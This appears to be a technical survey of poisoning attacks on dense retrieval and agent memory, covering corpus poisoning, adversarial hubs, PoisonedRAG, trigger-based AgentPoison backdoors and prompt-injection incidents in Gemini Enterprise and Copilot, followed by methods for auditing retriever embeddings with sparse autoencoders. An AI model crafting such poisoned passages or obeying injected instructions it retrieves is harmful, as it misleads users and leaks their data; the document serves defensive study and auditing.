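Earlier attacks on retrieval had edited passages to change their rank for one query or a small set. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tested whether a few new passages could reach a broad range of queries that the attacker had never seen. They expressed the retrieval condition as a high average similarity to a sample of queries:

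$$s(a)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_q(q)\cdot E_d(a)=\bar{q}\cdot E_d(a)$$

Here Q is the sample, E_q and E_d are the query and document encoders, a is the planted document, and q̄ is the average of the query embeddings. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out the second equality, which holds because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. The attacker therefore targets a single vector, q̄, however many queries the sample contains. The formula doesn't involve the rest of the corpus, so a high average does not guarantee retrieval. The planted document still has to outscore the genuine documents for each query.

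Zhong and colleagues planted passages in the corpora of two datasets, Natural Questions (2.6 million passages) and MS MARCO (8.8 million). They optimized these 50-token passages to match each dataset's training queries, then measured how often at least one reached the top 20 results for held-out test queries. Contriever without supervised training was the most vulnerable retriever, with a single planted passage reaching the top 20 for 84% of test queries on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO.

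The attack was much less effective against retrievers trained on labelled question–passage pairs. With 50 planted passages on Natural Questions, its success rate was 19% for the original Dense Passage Retrieval model, 34% for ANCE and 81% for the version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO. With 500 passages, still under 0.02% of the corpus, it was at least 50% for every single-vector retriever tested.

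The passages that Contriever wrongly retrieved also ranked highly for questions on subjects they were never fitted to. Zhong and colleagues inserted 50 passages fitted to Natural Questions into other corpora. At least one reached the top 20 for 94% of questions about finance and 70% of queries in ArguAna, a collection of arguments. They ran this test only on unsupervised Contriever, so it doesn't show that passages fitted to a stronger retriever would work as well on new subjects.

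The same passages almost never worked on a different encoder. The success rate was below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever, and it was zero against BM25. BM25 gives high scores to passages that contain a query's rare words, and a short passage can't contain the rare words of thousands of different queries. BM25 doesn't protect a single question, though, because the question's few rare words easily fit into one passage.

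Most of these passages were gibberish and met only the retrieval condition. When Zhong and colleagues required each passage to include a fixed piece of misinformation, the success rate against Contriever fell from 84% to 12% with one passage and from 98% to 60% with ten. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes a persistent trade-off in this literature between getting retrieved, changing the answer and going unnoticed.

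### Why one document can be close to many queries

If queries and documents are scattered independently around a common centre, the squared distance between any two is, on average, twice the squared distance from one to the centre. A query is therefore about 30% closer to the centre than to a random document (1/√2 ≈ 0.71). In a space with many dimensions, distances vary little around these averages, so hardly any document lies near the centre. A document planted there would be closer to most queries than any other document except those that really match them.

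A *hub* is a point that is unusually close to many others. Hubs occur naturally, but an attacker can make far stronger ones. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) studied a system that finds images from text captions. One image they altered ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries, while the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. Images are easier to manipulate than text because pixel values, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts.

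Some encoders make the attack easier by placing all texts in roughly the same direction, a property called *anisotropy*. Suppose that random texts have an average cosine of 0.64 because they share one common direction. A document that points exactly along this direction has a cosine of √0.64 = 0.8 with every query. An ordinary document scores as high only if the part of its vector outside the common direction has a cosine of 0.44 with the matching part of the query. If the average cosine were only 0.04, the document along the common direction would score 0.2, and an ordinary document would need a cosine of just 0.17 outside that direction to match it.

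Limited evidence also suggests that more anisotropic encoders are more vulnerable to planted documents. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that E5, which is strongly anisotropic, was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM, which is only slightly anisotropic. Li and colleagues compared seven retrievers on MS MARCO and found a correlation of 0.91 between average cosine similarity and attack success.

Systems that rank by dot product have a further weakness, because the score depends on the length of the document's vector. Doubling the vector's length doubles the document's score for every query it already resembles. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that successful planted passages had unusually long vectors in such systems. Contriever ranks by dot product, and many early studies relied on it, so their results probably make dense retrieval look more fragile than it generally is.

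An attacker who can only write text is limited to embeddings that some text produces. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can insert vectors directly, for example by publishing a dataset with precomputed embeddings. When planted vectors made up about 1% of the database and were placed at its overall centre, they appeared in roughly 30% of top-ten results. Placing them at the centres of separate topics raised this to about 80%. But 1% is fifty times the share that Zhong and colleagues planted. An operator could also block this version of the attack by computing every embedding from its text.

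### Newer retrievers

Most recent retrievers resist the original attack much better. Li and colleagues repeated it on the eight retrievers they had tested for sensitivity to wording. As before, they used full access to the encoder to fit the planted documents to training queries, and counted a success when at least one planted document reached the top 20 for a test query. Each cell below gives the percentage of test queries for which the attack succeeded, first with 10 planted documents, then with 50.

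| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78.8 → 94.8 | 49.0 → 89.3 | 94.4 → 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 6.3 → 21.2 | 0.6 → 6.1 | 22.7 → 55.0 |
| Linq | 4.5 → 14.8 | 0.0 → 0.7 | 15.6 → 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 5.4 → 11.9 | 5.4 → 10.1 | 8.7 → 24.1 |
| DIVER | 10.6 → 20.7 | 5.6 → 8.4 | 3.7 → 13.5 |
| Qwen3 | 1.3 → 5.2 | 0.0 → 0.3 | 0.8 → 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 0.8 → 3.8 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.7 |
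| GTE | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

A retriever can look safe on one dataset and not on another. The attack's success rate against Linq was below 1% on MS MARCO but 44% on HotpotQA. Larger models seem to resist the attack better. On HotpotQA, planting 50 documents succeeded for 25% of queries against the smallest Qwen3 model and 11% against the largest. Nobody knows why GTE did so well, and its developers have not published the details of its training. Documents made for one retriever again failed on the others, with success rates below 1% for every pair.

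Li and colleagues call this white-box test the worst case, but it covers only one attack method. Ben-Tov and Sharif's stronger method outperformed that of Zhong and colleagues on the retrievers they tried. When they targeted a single topic, one passage reached the top ten for more than 65% of unseen queries on that topic. GTE's zeros therefore show only that it withstood one attack on a broad set of queries, which is limited evidence of safety.

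In another experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif promoted a fictitious phone brand in MS MARCO's corpus of more than eight million passages, to which they had added advertising for real brands. Ten ordinary promotional passages never appeared in the top ten results for questions about buying a phone. Ten optimised passages appeared there for 76% of questions that the attack had not used, making the fictitious brand about as visible as the iPhone.

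They also tested a complete system, the chat application OpenWebUI, with the seven Harry Potter books as its corpus. They inserted ten passages containing a hostile description of the main character. They had made these passages for a different corpus and reused them unchanged. The system retrieved at least one of the passages for 65% of 20 questions, but 35% of its answers portrayed the character negatively.

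### Attacks on a single question

PoisonedRAG targets one known question at a time. For example, an attacker might want the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" to be answered with "Tim Cook". Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions per dataset, and the generator, Google's PaLM 2, read the top five results. Each text had one component for each condition. Making the gibberish in the table below required a copy of the retriever, but the other texts could be made without access to it.

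| Planted texts | Measure | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish in the style of Zhong and colleagues | Share of top five | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| | Changed answers | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| False text with no tuning for retrieval | Share of top five | 48% | 99% | 36% |
| | Changed answers | 69% | 100% | 57% |
| PoisonedRAG | Share of top five | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| | Changed answers | 97% | 99% | 91% |

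The middle rows should worry an auditor most. A language model wrote these texts to support the false answer, and nobody adjusted them to suit the retriever. They still changed more than half of the answers on every dataset. Retrieval training teaches an encoder to place a question near passages that answer it. A passage that names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI concerns the right company and job and has the form of an answer. It differs from a true passage by one name, and the encoder cannot check which name is correct.

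A sparse autoencoder has the same limitation. Its features for OpenAI and for chief executives would both be active, which would correctly explain why the retriever returned the passage but would not show that the passage is false. Gibberish whose embedding lies at the centre of many unrelated queries is more likely to have an unusual sparse code, which is one reason detectors tend to do better against it than against fluent false passages.

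These success rates depend on planted texts crowding out the genuine ones. When Zou and colleagues let the generator read more than five documents, genuine texts entered its input and fewer answers changed. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only if the retrieved documents include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer. The rates also may not hold for current generators, since those tested date from 2023 or earlier.

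Many of these experiments also use a simpler pipeline than real products do. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that existing attacks become much less effective once a system splits documents into chunks and reranks the results. An attack designed to account for both steps did substantially better.

### Attacks on an agent's memory

Some agents store records of past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples to follow. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted records that show a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a self-driving car. They designed the attack so that the agent retrieves these records only when a request contains a particular phrase, the *trigger*, and otherwise behaves normally. Average accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by only 0.74 percentage points, so an operator who tests the agent with ordinary requests would see almost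 nothing wrong.

The attack needs more access than attacks on public corpora, because the attacker must be able to write to the agent's memory or knowledge base and the trigger must appear in the user's request. But it takes only a few planted records. Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted 20 in a driving agent's memory of about 23,000, 4 among 10,000 passages for a question-answering agent, and 2 among about 700 in the memory of an agent that handles health records.

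Averaged over the three agents, two language models and two types of retriever, the agent retrieved only planted records in 81.2% of tests. When it did, it chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The final harmful outcome, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of tests.

The last figure may include failures that the attack didn't cause. In one setup, the health-records agent chose the attacker's action in 7.7% of the tests where retrieval succeeded, but the harmful outcome occurred in 68.9% of all tests. The same agent handled only 34.4% of requests correctly without the trigger. To estimate the attack's effect fairly, one would subtract the rate at which the same outcome occurs with a clean memory.

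Unlike the passages in the earlier experiments, these triggers often worked on encoders they were not designed for, including one that OpenAI offers only as an online service. A likely reason is that the request and the planted record contain the same phrase, which would bring their embeddings closer together in almost any encoder.

An attacker may be able to plant false material in an agent's memory without write access to it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, lets the attacker change only the result of a tool the agent uses. At the end of the session, the agent's memory system stores what happened, including the false material, and may retrieve it in later sessions. Because the system can rewrite or merge entries as it stores them, the text an auditor finds in memory may not match anything the attacker wrote.

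### Incidents in deployed assistants

The best-documented case involving retrieval is GeminiJack, a flaw that Noma Security found in Google's Gemini Enterprise and disclosed in December 2025. According to Noma's report, quoted in Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*, an attacker only had to share a document, calendar invitation or email containing hidden instructions. When an employee ran an ordinary search, for example for the company's budgets, the assistant retrieved the planted text and could leak confidential data. This is a form of *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read.

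Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google fixed a flaw in Gemini Enterprise by changing how the product interacts with its retrieval and indexing systems. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* says attackers could have exploited the flaw, so it counts as a research finding, not a known attack.

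Researchers have found similar problems in Microsoft's Copilot. According to *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), Zenity Labs reported that "all you need is one document" to mislead it reliably. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) disclosed flaws involving Word documents after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported that the security company Varonis had found a chain of flaws, since patched, that included lasting changes to the assistant's memory.

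The evidence of real use is firmer for attacks on memory. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to make AI assistants remember a business as a trusted source. Most were in the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites, and clicking one opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in. All the companies were legitimate businesses promoting themselves.

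These prompts reached the assistants through links, without any search of a corpus. Microsoft counted attempts, and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. The prompts were also requests in ordinary English, so a filter that looks for gibberish would let them through.

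## Training a sparse autoencoder on retriever embeddings

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of SAEs on text embeddings. The researchers embedded the abstracts of 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 computer science papers with an OpenAI model that gives each text a vector of 1,536 numbers. They trained separate SAEs for the two fields, varying the number of available features (m) from two to nine times the number of dimensions and the number active per text (k) from 16 to 128.

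Their main measure was *normalised error*, which divides the SAE's squared error by the error of always guessing the average embedding. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that does no better than the average scores 1. For a fixed k, the error fell as a power of m:

$$\text{error}(m)=c\,m^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha\text{ between }0.12\text{ and }0.18$$

Doubling m therefore cuts the error by only 8% to 12%, and halving the error would take about 50 to 320 times as many features. More training computation reduced the error just as slowly.

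Larger SAEs also had narrower features. A broad feature in a small SAE often split into several features in a larger SAE, each covering part of the same subject. Within a single SAE, O'Neill and colleagues found *feature families*, in which a general parent feature is active alongside several more specific children. To find them, they counted how often each pair of features was active on the same abstract, kept the strongest links, and pointed each link from the more common feature to the rarer one. A typical family had five to seven features. In astronomy, a parent and a child were active together roughly 7 to 12 times as often as two children were. In computer science, the ratio was between 1 and 4, so the hierarchy was much less clear.

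This work is now mainly of historical interest. Each SAE covered a single field, and O'Neill and colleagues expected general text to need at least two to three times as many features. They also didn't test whether the rebuilt embeddings still retrieved the right documents on a standard benchmark. Later researchers made that test central, and it affects most of the training choices described below.

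### Pooled embeddings or token states

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the usual input to an SAE, which is the internal state that a language model computes for a single token at a particular layer. A retriever's encoder also computes such states, then merges them into one embedding for the whole text, called the *pooled embedding*. An auditor could train an SAE on either the token states or the pooled embedding.

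The pooled embedding is usually better for explaining a retrieval, because the retriever computes its scores from it. It is also much easier to obtain. For example, Bouchacourt and Brison trained one of their medical SAEs on embeddings from Google's Gemini embedding model, which returns only the final vectors to customers.

Token states can show where in a document a feature occurs, and they may keep details that are lost when averaging them into one embedding. But a feature that is strong in only one of 500 tokens has little effect on the score, because averaging dilutes it.

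Retrievers such as ColBERT are an exception because they compare token vectors directly. *No More K-means* (2026) trains an SAE for these retrievers and shows that comparing sparse codes preserves the original matching if the reconstruction error is small and the active features' directions are nearly perpendicular. The second condition is necessary because two texts that share no features can still have reconstructed vectors with a high dot product if their features have overlapping directions. Comparing sparse codes would miss that similarity.

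### Training texts

An SAE trains on the encoder's output vectors, so the encoder has to process each text only once. *PUMA* (2026), which makes sparse versions of embeddings for images and text, stores these vectors and does all further training on them. This keeps the compute needed low. For *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park and colleagues embedded 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and half a million queries with the SimLM encoder. Training one SAE on these embeddings took about 350 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

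The training set should include queries as well as documents. Explaining a retrieval score involves comparing the query's features with the document's, and an SAE trained only on long documents may reconstruct short queries badly. Bouchacourt and Brison had 244,600 medical texts but only 1,400 training queries, so they went through the queries many times for each pass over the texts.

The training corpus affects which features the SAE can learn. An SAE trained on web searches may have no feature for a company's internal product, and would represent a document about it with more general features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report that sampling specialised text more heavily helps SAEs capture rare concepts. For an audit, the natural training set is the agent's own corpus and its logged queries,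 perhaps with public text added if the corpus is small.

A dictionary also works for only one encoder, because another encoder represents the same subject with a different direction. When Park and colleagues extended their method to two other retrievers, they trained new SAEs for both.

### How many features

Published SAEs differ greatly in size. The largest in the table below comes from *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024), which worked with BGE, a widely used open encoder.

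| Study | Encoder (dimensions) | Training texts | m | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | text-embedding-3-small (1,536) | 425,000 abstracts, in two separate sets | 3,072 to 9,216 in the main models | 16 to 64 in the main models |
| Kang and colleagues | BGE-base (768) | MS MARCO | More than 194,000 | 32 to 128 |
| *Decoding Dense Embeddings* | SimLM (768) | 8.8 million passages, 0.5 million queries | 24,576 | 32 to 128 |
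| Bouchacourt and Brison | BGE-large (1,024) | 244,600 medical texts, 1,400 queries | 3,072 | 64 to 256 |

A larger k gives a more accurate reconstruction, since the SAE can use more directions for each text. But the auditor then has a longer list to read, and the individual features tend to be harder to describe. Setting k too high can also make the SAE miss true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data made from 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. We can't infer the best k for embeddings from this result, because nobody knows the true features of a real encoder.

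Adding features to the dictionary reduces the SAE's error on its training data, as the power law shows, but can make it worse on other text. Bouchacourt and Brison tested three values of m on MIRIAD, a medical corpus they hadn't used for training. With BGE embeddings and k = 128, NDCG@10 fell from 71.8 with 3,072 features to 68.5 with 9,216 and 64.5 with 21,504. For every sparse setting they tried, the smallest m was best or tied for best on all six of their datasets. Their training corpus was much smaller than those of Park and colleagues or Kang and colleagues, so larger dictionaries may be safer with millions of training texts.

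Large dictionaries can also be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe *absorption*, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one. A document could have an active "kidney stones" feature and an inactive "kidney disease" feature although it is about both. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a subject is missing from an embedding just because one feature for it is inactive.

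### TopK, BatchTopK and dead features

Early SAEs encouraged sparsity by penalizing the total size of the activations, which also pushed the useful activations below their proper values. Keeping only the k largest activations avoids this problem, and the idea goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013).

TopK gives every text the same number of features, though a page on a dozen subjects needs more than a one-line note. *BatchTopK* instead keeps the largest activations across a whole training batch, with an average of k per text. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two texts, one with activations of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1, and the other with 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps the two largest from each text, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, three from the first text and one from the second.

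After training, a text's code shouldn't depend on the other texts in its batch, so BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold. Park and colleagues set theirs to the average of the k-th largest activation across the data. A fixed threshold might help an auditor with long documents in which the feature for the answer is weak, because a text can keep more than k features. But a text whose activations are all weak may keep very few.

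The evidence doesn't favour one rule in every setting. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructs language-model states better than TopK but has mixed results against JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of SAE on retrieval embeddings and chose TopK with k = 256 because they judged that it best balanced reconstruction, retrieval and feature coherence.

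Both rules can leave *dead features*, which are never active. Training improves only the features that the rule selects, so a feature that stops being selected stops improving. O'Neill and colleagues and Park and colleagues both added an auxiliary loss to revive dead features. This loss trains the dead features closest to being active, usually 2k of them, to predict the part of the embedding that the active features failed to rebuild. O'Neill and colleagues ended up with no dead features.

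Most of these SAEs fix the length of every feature's direction at one. Otherwise, the SAE could halve a direction's length and double the feature's activations without changing the reconstruction, so activations of different features wouldn't be comparable. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, and reports that this makes training more stable.

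### Preserving the ranking

An SAE can rebuild every embedding fairly accurately and still change the search results. If q is the query's embedding, x is a document's and x̂ is the rebuilt version, then the document's score changes by

$$q\cdot\hat{x}-q\cdot x=q\cdot(\hat{x}-x).$$

Only the part of the error that lies along the query's direction affects the score. If the query vector has length 1 and the error has length 0.3, the score can change by up to 0.3 in either direction. If the error points in a random direction in 768 dimensions, the typical change is only about 0.01, which is still enough to swap the ranking of two documents with nearly equal scores.

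The standard reconstruction loss is computed on one text at a time, so it can't show whether two search results have swapped places. *CARE* (2026), a method for compressing documents into short identifiers, gives an example of two reconstructions with the same error per document, only one of which reverses the top two results. An additional loss can compare the rankings produced by the original and reconstructed embeddings.

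Kang and colleagues used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\sum_q\sum_{d\in D^+}P(q,d)\,\log\frac{P(q,d)}{P(\hat q,\hat d)},\qquad P(q,d)=\frac{e^{f(q,d)}}{\sum_{d'\in D^+}e^{f(q,d')}}$$

Here f(q, d) is the retrieval score, such as the dot product, and D⁺ is a list of documents for the query q. The fraction on the right turns the scores into shares that add up to one, with higher-scoring documents getting larger shares. The loss is zero when the rebuilt embeddings, q̂ and d̂, give the same shares as the originals, and it grows as the shares differ more.

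This loss needs no human relevance judgments. Kang and colleagues used the original embeddings to draw 16 documents per query, so the retriever's own scores served as the target. That suits an audit, whose purpose is to describe what the retriever does, including its mistakes. But the loss covers only those 16 documents. If a document outside the list rises to the top of the results, only the ordinary reconstruction loss penalizes the change.

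Kang and colleagues trained two SAEs that differed only in whether they used the KL term, then ranked documents by their sparse codes with k = 128. MRR on MS MARCO was 0.3306 with the term and 0.2760 without it.

The scale of the scores also affects the loss. Suppose two documents have cosines of 0.80 and 0.75 with the query. The formula gives them shares of 0.512 and 0.488, so swapping them adds only 0.00125 to the loss. *CARE* divides the cosines by a *temperature* of 0.05 before applying the formula. The shares become 0.73 and 0.27, and the same swap adds 0.46, about 370 times as much.

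*What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers* (2026) describes a related failure in small retrievers trained to imitate a large one. Some losses mostly trained the small retriever to reproduce the narrow range of the scores rather than the ranking. A loss based on correlation, which ignores the scores' scale and offset, avoided this.

Matching embeddings directly sometimes works better than a ranking loss. *NanoVDR* (2026) trains a small text encoder to imitate a much larger retriever for images of documents. Matching the large model's embeddings beat a KL ranking loss by 1.1, 4.0 and 2.5 points of NDCG@5 on the three versions of its benchmark. But *NanoVDR*'s encoder can output any vector, while an SAE must reconstruct each text's embedding from only k directions, so it will always make some errors. A ranking loss helps to put those errors where they do less harm. Kang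 and colleagues' comparison is also more relevant because it used an SAE.

### When labels are needed

Bouchacourt and Brison used a different loss, *InfoNCE*, which learns from pairs of a query and a document that people have marked as relevant to it. For a batch of B pairs, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s_{i,i}/\tau}}{e^{s_{i,i}/\tau}+\sum_{j\in Z_i^-}e^{s_{i,j}/\tau}}$$

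where s_{i,j} is the cosine similarity between the sparse code of query i and that of document j, and τ is the temperature. The set Z_i⁻ contains documents that serve as wrong answers. They are the documents paired with the other queries in the batch, plus a batch of texts from the corpus. If one of these is also marked as relevant to the query, the loss leaves it out. Training minimises the reconstruction loss plus a small multiple of this one, which pulls each query's code towards the right document and away from the others.

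Bouchacourt and Brison chose labels because they didn't trust the original scores enough. Their medical study used specialised texts and encoders whose training data is undocumented, so copying the original rankings might have meant copying poor ones. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, could reasonably assume that BGE ranks MS MARCO passages well.

The table shows their NDCG@10 scores, in per cent, for Gemini embeddings with k = 64. They trained the SAEs only on CURE, a collection of clinical questions.

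| Test set | Original embeddings | Sparse codes, reconstruction loss only | Sparse codes, with InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 52.8 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| MIRIAD | 84.9 | 76.2 | 76.3 |
| R2MED Medical Sciences | 52.5 | 43.1 | 39.6 |

On CURE, InfoNCE more than made up for the loss from sparsity. On the other two datasets, it made no difference or slightly lowered scores, and the codes still scored well below the original embeddings. Across all three encoders and every sparse setting, leaving out InfoNCE lowered CURE scores by 7 to 12 points but usually changed the other scores by less than two points.

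The gain on CURE is useful to a team that wants to replace its retriever with one that ranks by sparse codes, but less useful to an auditor. An SAE that scores five points above the retriever has learned something about relevance that the retriever hasn't, so its features may give a sensible reason for a ranking that the retriever produced in another way. The KL loss is therefore the safer choice for explaining an existing retriever, while InfoNCE makes more sense for building a new one.

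Labels are also expensive. Each CURE test query has 39 relevant documents on average, and few companies have anything similar for their private files. *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers* suggests using a large retriever's scores on its own top-ranked documents instead. These scores gave small retrievers most of the benefit of labels, largely because the top document could stand in for the right answer. The paper does not test whether this works as well for SAEs.

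### What reconstruction costs

Researchers measure what an SAE loses by replacing the original embeddings with its reconstructions and running the same searches. The next table gives Kang and colleagues' MRR for BGE, and Park and colleagues' MRR@10 and normalised error for SimLM.

| k | BGE, MS MARCO | BGE, BEIR | SimLM, MS MARCO | SimLM, normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.3605 | 0.3699 | 0.411 | – |
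| 32 | 0.2984 | 0.2549 | 0.328 | 0.190 |
| 64 | 0.3194 | 0.2913 | 0.347 | 0.146 |
| 128 | 0.3455 | 0.3407 | 0.371 | 0.107 |

With k = 128, the BGE embeddings lost 4% of their MRR on MS MARCO, the SAE's training data, and 8% on BEIR datasets. With k = 32, the losses were 17% and 31%. An SAE with short, readable codes can therefore seem acceptable on familiar text but perform much worse on a new corpus.

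The SimLM embeddings lost 10% at k = 128. Kang and colleagues had a smaller loss and, unlike Park and colleagues, used a KL term. The KL term may not explain the difference, because the two studies also used different encoders and Kang and colleagues' dictionary was about eight times as large.

A raw mean squared error can make a reconstruction seem more accurate than it is. Kang and colleagues report an error of 0.00011 for k = 128 on MS MARCO. If a vector of 768 numbers has length one, its average squared coordinate is 1/768, or about 0.0013, so the error is about 8% of that average. On BEIR it is about 15%.

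Park and colleagues also measured recall@1000 on MS MARCO, which fell only from 0.986 to 0.980 with k = 128. The right document was almost always still in the first thousand, but it was more often ranked too low for an agent that reads only five documents to see it.

They also measured how well the two rankings agreed, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. The correlation was about 0.96 on two sets of web searches with detailed relevance judgments. On NFCorpus, a nutrition collection that wasn't in the SAE's training data, it was 0.81 for k = 32 and 0.90 for k = 128.

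An agent can end up reading entirely different documents even when the correlation is very close to 1. For example, if the SAE swaps the top five documents in a corpus of 1,000 with the next five and leaves the rest in place, Spearman's correlation is still above 0.99999, but an agent that reads only the top five would get five different documents.

### Drawing out features that a plain SAE misses

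An SAE may also miss features that are weak or spread out in the embedding, even when they are important for retrieval. Cai and colleagues address this with *feature elicitors*, small networks that emphasise different aspects of a document's meaning.

They started with 11,796 documents from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A language model wrote three texts about each one: a summary, a description of what the document could be useful for, and up to 20 questions with answers. The retriever's encoder then embedded these texts. For each type of text, Cai and colleagues trained a network to predict its embedding directly from the document's embedding z:

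$$P_t(z)=\text{Norm}\big(A_{2,t}\tanh(A_{1,t}\,z)\big)$$

Here t is the type of text, A₁ and A₂ are learned matrices, and Norm scales the result to length one. Each network takes a minute or two to train. Once the networks are trained, an auditor can produce all three *views* of a new document without using a language model to generate text.

They trained a single SAE on the embeddings of queries, documents and generated texts, using a larger set of 84,860 documents. To explain a match, the method looks for features active in the query and in either the original document embedding or at least one of the document's views.

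In one example, the query is about Karl Marx's account of profit, and the document is a passage by Marx on surplus value. A plain SAE found two shared features, which a language model described as "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". Either description could apply to thousands of economics texts. The new SAE found the feature "Capitalist employment and wage labor" in the original embedding. Two more features, one for surplus value and one for prices, wages and income distribution, appeared only in the views.

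An elicitor can't recover a fact that the encoder lost, but it can reweight the parts of the embedding. A feature that TopK removed because it ranked three-hundredth in the original may be among the strongest in the summary view.

This could mislead auditors, because an elicitor learns what summaries of similar documents usually contain and could activate a feature that is typical of those documents but absent from this one. The retriever also computes its score from the original embedding, on which the SAE did not activate the feature. A feature that appears only in a view is therefore a hypothesis, which auditors can test by changing the original embedding. Cai and colleagues ran such tests on groups of features.

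Their SAE also had a lower reconstruction error than the plain SAE at every k from 16 to 512, and more of its features were active on the test documents. Some of that improvement may come from the extra training texts, since the plain SAE was trained only on original embeddings.

### Checks before using a dictionary

Published results come from public datasets, so an auditor has to repeat the main measurements on the agent's own corpus and logged queries. The auditor should calculate the normalised error separately for queries and documents, and for each text as well as on average. The average error can be low even when the SAE reconstructs some groups of documents badly, such as tables or source code. The SAE's features are a poor guide to why the retriever returned those documents.

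Rank agreement is best measured over the number of documents the agent reads. If an agent reads five documents per search, the auditor can run each logged query with the original and the reconstructed embeddings and count the documents that appear in both top fives. If a document drops out of the top five after reconstruction, its features don't fully explain why the retriever returned it.

Counting how many texts activate each feature reveals two further problems. The first is that some features are never active on the corpus, which wastes capacity. Park and colleagues' index, which kept only the strongest features of each passage, contained only 11,709 of 24,576 features with k = 32, and 18,679 with k = 128. Some of the missing features may have been active but too weak to be included. The second problem is that some features are active on almost every text. One feature, described as "Definitions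 and concept distinctions in text", had by far the highest activation of the features they listed for a passage about prices in the 1960s, but it was so common that weighting features by rarity reduced its value to zero.

All of this requires access to the embeddings. Cai and colleagues note that their method can't be applied directly to a service that reveals only rankings or scores, and the same is true of any SAE trained on embeddings. If the service uses a public encoder, auditors could compute the embeddings themselves, then check that they reproduce the service's rankings. If the encoder is private, the operator has to supply the stored document vectors and the vector of each query as the search used it, after any rewriting.

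## Labelling the features and testing the labels

A dictionary of 24,576 features is too large for a person to label by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels, then test them. A label can fail its test because it describes the feature badly, or because the feature responds to unrelated texts that no single label would fit.

### How a feature gets its label

In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park and colleagues took every feature that was active on at least one MS MARCO passage and collected the 30 passages that activated it most. They gave these passages, with their activations, to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it to describe the feature in one to eight words. The model labelled feature 8983, for example, "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960".

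Bouchacourt and Brison labelled the features with MedGemma, a medical language model with four billion parameters. For each feature, they gave it the five passages and five queries with the highest activations, plus two passages on which the feature was inactive. The inactive passages help the model avoid labels that fit the whole corpus, such as "medical research" in a medical corpus. For feature 2177, the model wrote the topic "bone" and a sentence about bone tissue, regeneration, remodelling and cells.

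They also made labels without a language model, by listing the words that were unusually common in a feature's top ten texts. For feature 2177, these were "bone", "osteomyelitis", "cells", "bone grafts" and "recognised". The last word was presumably common in those ten texts by chance.

Kang and colleagues looked for the words that activate a feature. They ran the encoder on longer and longer beginnings of the 512 documents that activated the feature most, to see where the activation rose. A tool called Neuron to Graph then removed the surrounding words that made little difference and tried substitutes for the words that mattered. GPT-4o mini turned the resulting patterns into a short list of words.

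All these labels describe a feature where it is most active. In Park and colleagues' SAE with k = 32, the average feature is active on roughly 11,000 of the 8.8 million passages. The 30 examples are less than 0.3% of those 11,000, and the label may not fit the rest.

### Finding the intruder

The intruder test checks whether the passages that most activate a feature have something in common. Park and colleagues mixed a feature's top nine passages with one random passage that didn't activate it, then asked GPT-4.1 mini to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

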